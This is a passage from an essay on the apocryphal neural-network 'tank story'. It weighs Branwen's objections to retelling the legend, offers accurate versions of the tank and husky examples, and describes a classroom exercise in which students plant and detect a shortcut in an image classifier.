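Branwen thinks that people should stop telling the tank story, partly because fiction already has too much influence on how people think about AI. Discussions of its risks, for example, often turn to the *Terminator* films. Telling one doubtful story also seems to make it easier to tell another. Hayles called the tank story "perhaps apocryphal", then told a second story that she described the same way, which would be a good example of people learning a shortcut if someone could confirm it. In that story, American soldiers trained on simulators in which a destroyed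 tank burst into flames. In the 1991 Gulf War, some of them fired four or five times as much ammunition as they needed at Iraqi tanks, supposedly because no flames appeared.

He also objects that the story doesn't show how common or how serious the problem is. That is true of every anecdote, including Dietterich's. But with a documented case, students can find out how far the accuracy fell, who noticed, and how. A paper answers these questions for the pneumonia networks, while the only answers for the tanks are conflicting ones that tellers made up.

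The story's vagueness also lets people attach it to other kinds of problems. Harrowell told it together with one about a London medical school whose system had learned that its successful students were usually white. Branwen points out that the two problems differ. If white students at a school do succeed more often, for whatever reason, the pattern will still be there next year, and the objection to using it has to be about fairness or the pattern's cause. The clouds in the tank photos were only an accident of when the photos were taken. A class that hears the two stories together may wrongly conclude that better sampling would fix both problems.

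Branwen's worry about complacency is more convincing. In the legend the network fails completely, the cause is almost funny, and someone finds it by looking at the sky in the photos. Listeners can easily conclude that neural networks are toys and that a sensible person would spot the trouble. Branwen contrasts this with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often in ways a person wouldn't notice, so that a normally accurate network gets them wrong. Ordinary shortcuts can also be hard to see, as the horse tags were.

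His last objection is that legends are useless to researchers who build tools for finding shortcuts, because these researchers need real test cases. The developers of LIME made one by planting a shortcut. A planted shortcut can also help students, since the teacher knows the right answer and the class can check it.

Writers on medicine faced a similar choice about a quotation. For years, they had cited William Stewart, a former US Surgeon General, as saying that infectious diseases were conquered. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces this to people who recalled his remarks more than twenty years later, and then to a publication with a wrong citation. Stewart never made the claim, but many other prominent doctors did in print, so writers could make the same point without quoting him.

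To show that shortcuts occur in practice, teachers need a documented case rather than the tank legend. The legend is still useful for working through the arithmetic, or for a lesson on how stories spread, as long as the class knows that no one has found a source. The husky example is worth keeping because it is a real experiment with a good picture, but it tested whether people notice a flaw.

A warning at the end of a story is easily left out when the story is retold, as Fraser's was. Building the warning into the plot is safer, because the story then makes no sense without it.

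### Two accurate versions

For the husky:

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice its flaw. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. Of 27 people with a background in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue before seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced the classifier, and 25 did afterwards.

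For the tanks:

A legend with no known source says that an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The legend may have grown out of a remark that Edward Fredkin remembered making at a talk in the early 1960s, when he asked whether a network trained on pictures of tanks had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

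### An exercise for a class

Students can also plant a shortcut themselves, using mugs, shoes, a dark cloth, a light cloth and a phone. They take 40 photographs of each combination of object and cloth, with as many different mugs and shoes as they can find. They take the pictures in random order so that changes in daylight don't become a second shortcut.

The teacher then sorts the pictures into these sets:

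| Set | Mugs on dark | Mugs on light | Shoes on dark | Shoes on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, training | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Planted, held-out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sound, training | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Sound, held-out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Crossed test | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

1. Half the teams get the planted pictures and half the sound ones, already converted into numbers so that nobody can see the cloths. Each team trains a logistic regression on them, for which grey pictures of 32 × 32 pixels are enough.
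2. Each team measures its accuracy on its held-out set and writes down whether it would trust the classifier, and why. The planted teams will probably have the better scores.
3. The teams look at their photographs, name any cue they suspect, and try a rule that uses only that cue. For the cloth, average brightness will do.
4. Everyone runs the crossed test. A classifier that goes entirely by the cloth gets none of the 40 pictures right if it learned from the planted set, and one that goes by the object gets all of them. Pure guessing gives between 14 and 26 about 96% of the time, so a score of 13 or less is good evidence of a shortcut.
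5. The planted teams retrain on the sound training set and run the crossed test again.

The husky experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so some teams in this exercise are given one. If those teams become as suspicious in the second step as the teams whose classifier has a planted shortcut, the class has only learned to distrust every classifier.

To test whether the legend works, a teacher could tell it to a random half of the teams before they start, then count how many in each half suspect the cloth in the third step. One class has too few teams to give a reliable answer, but several classes could pool their counts.
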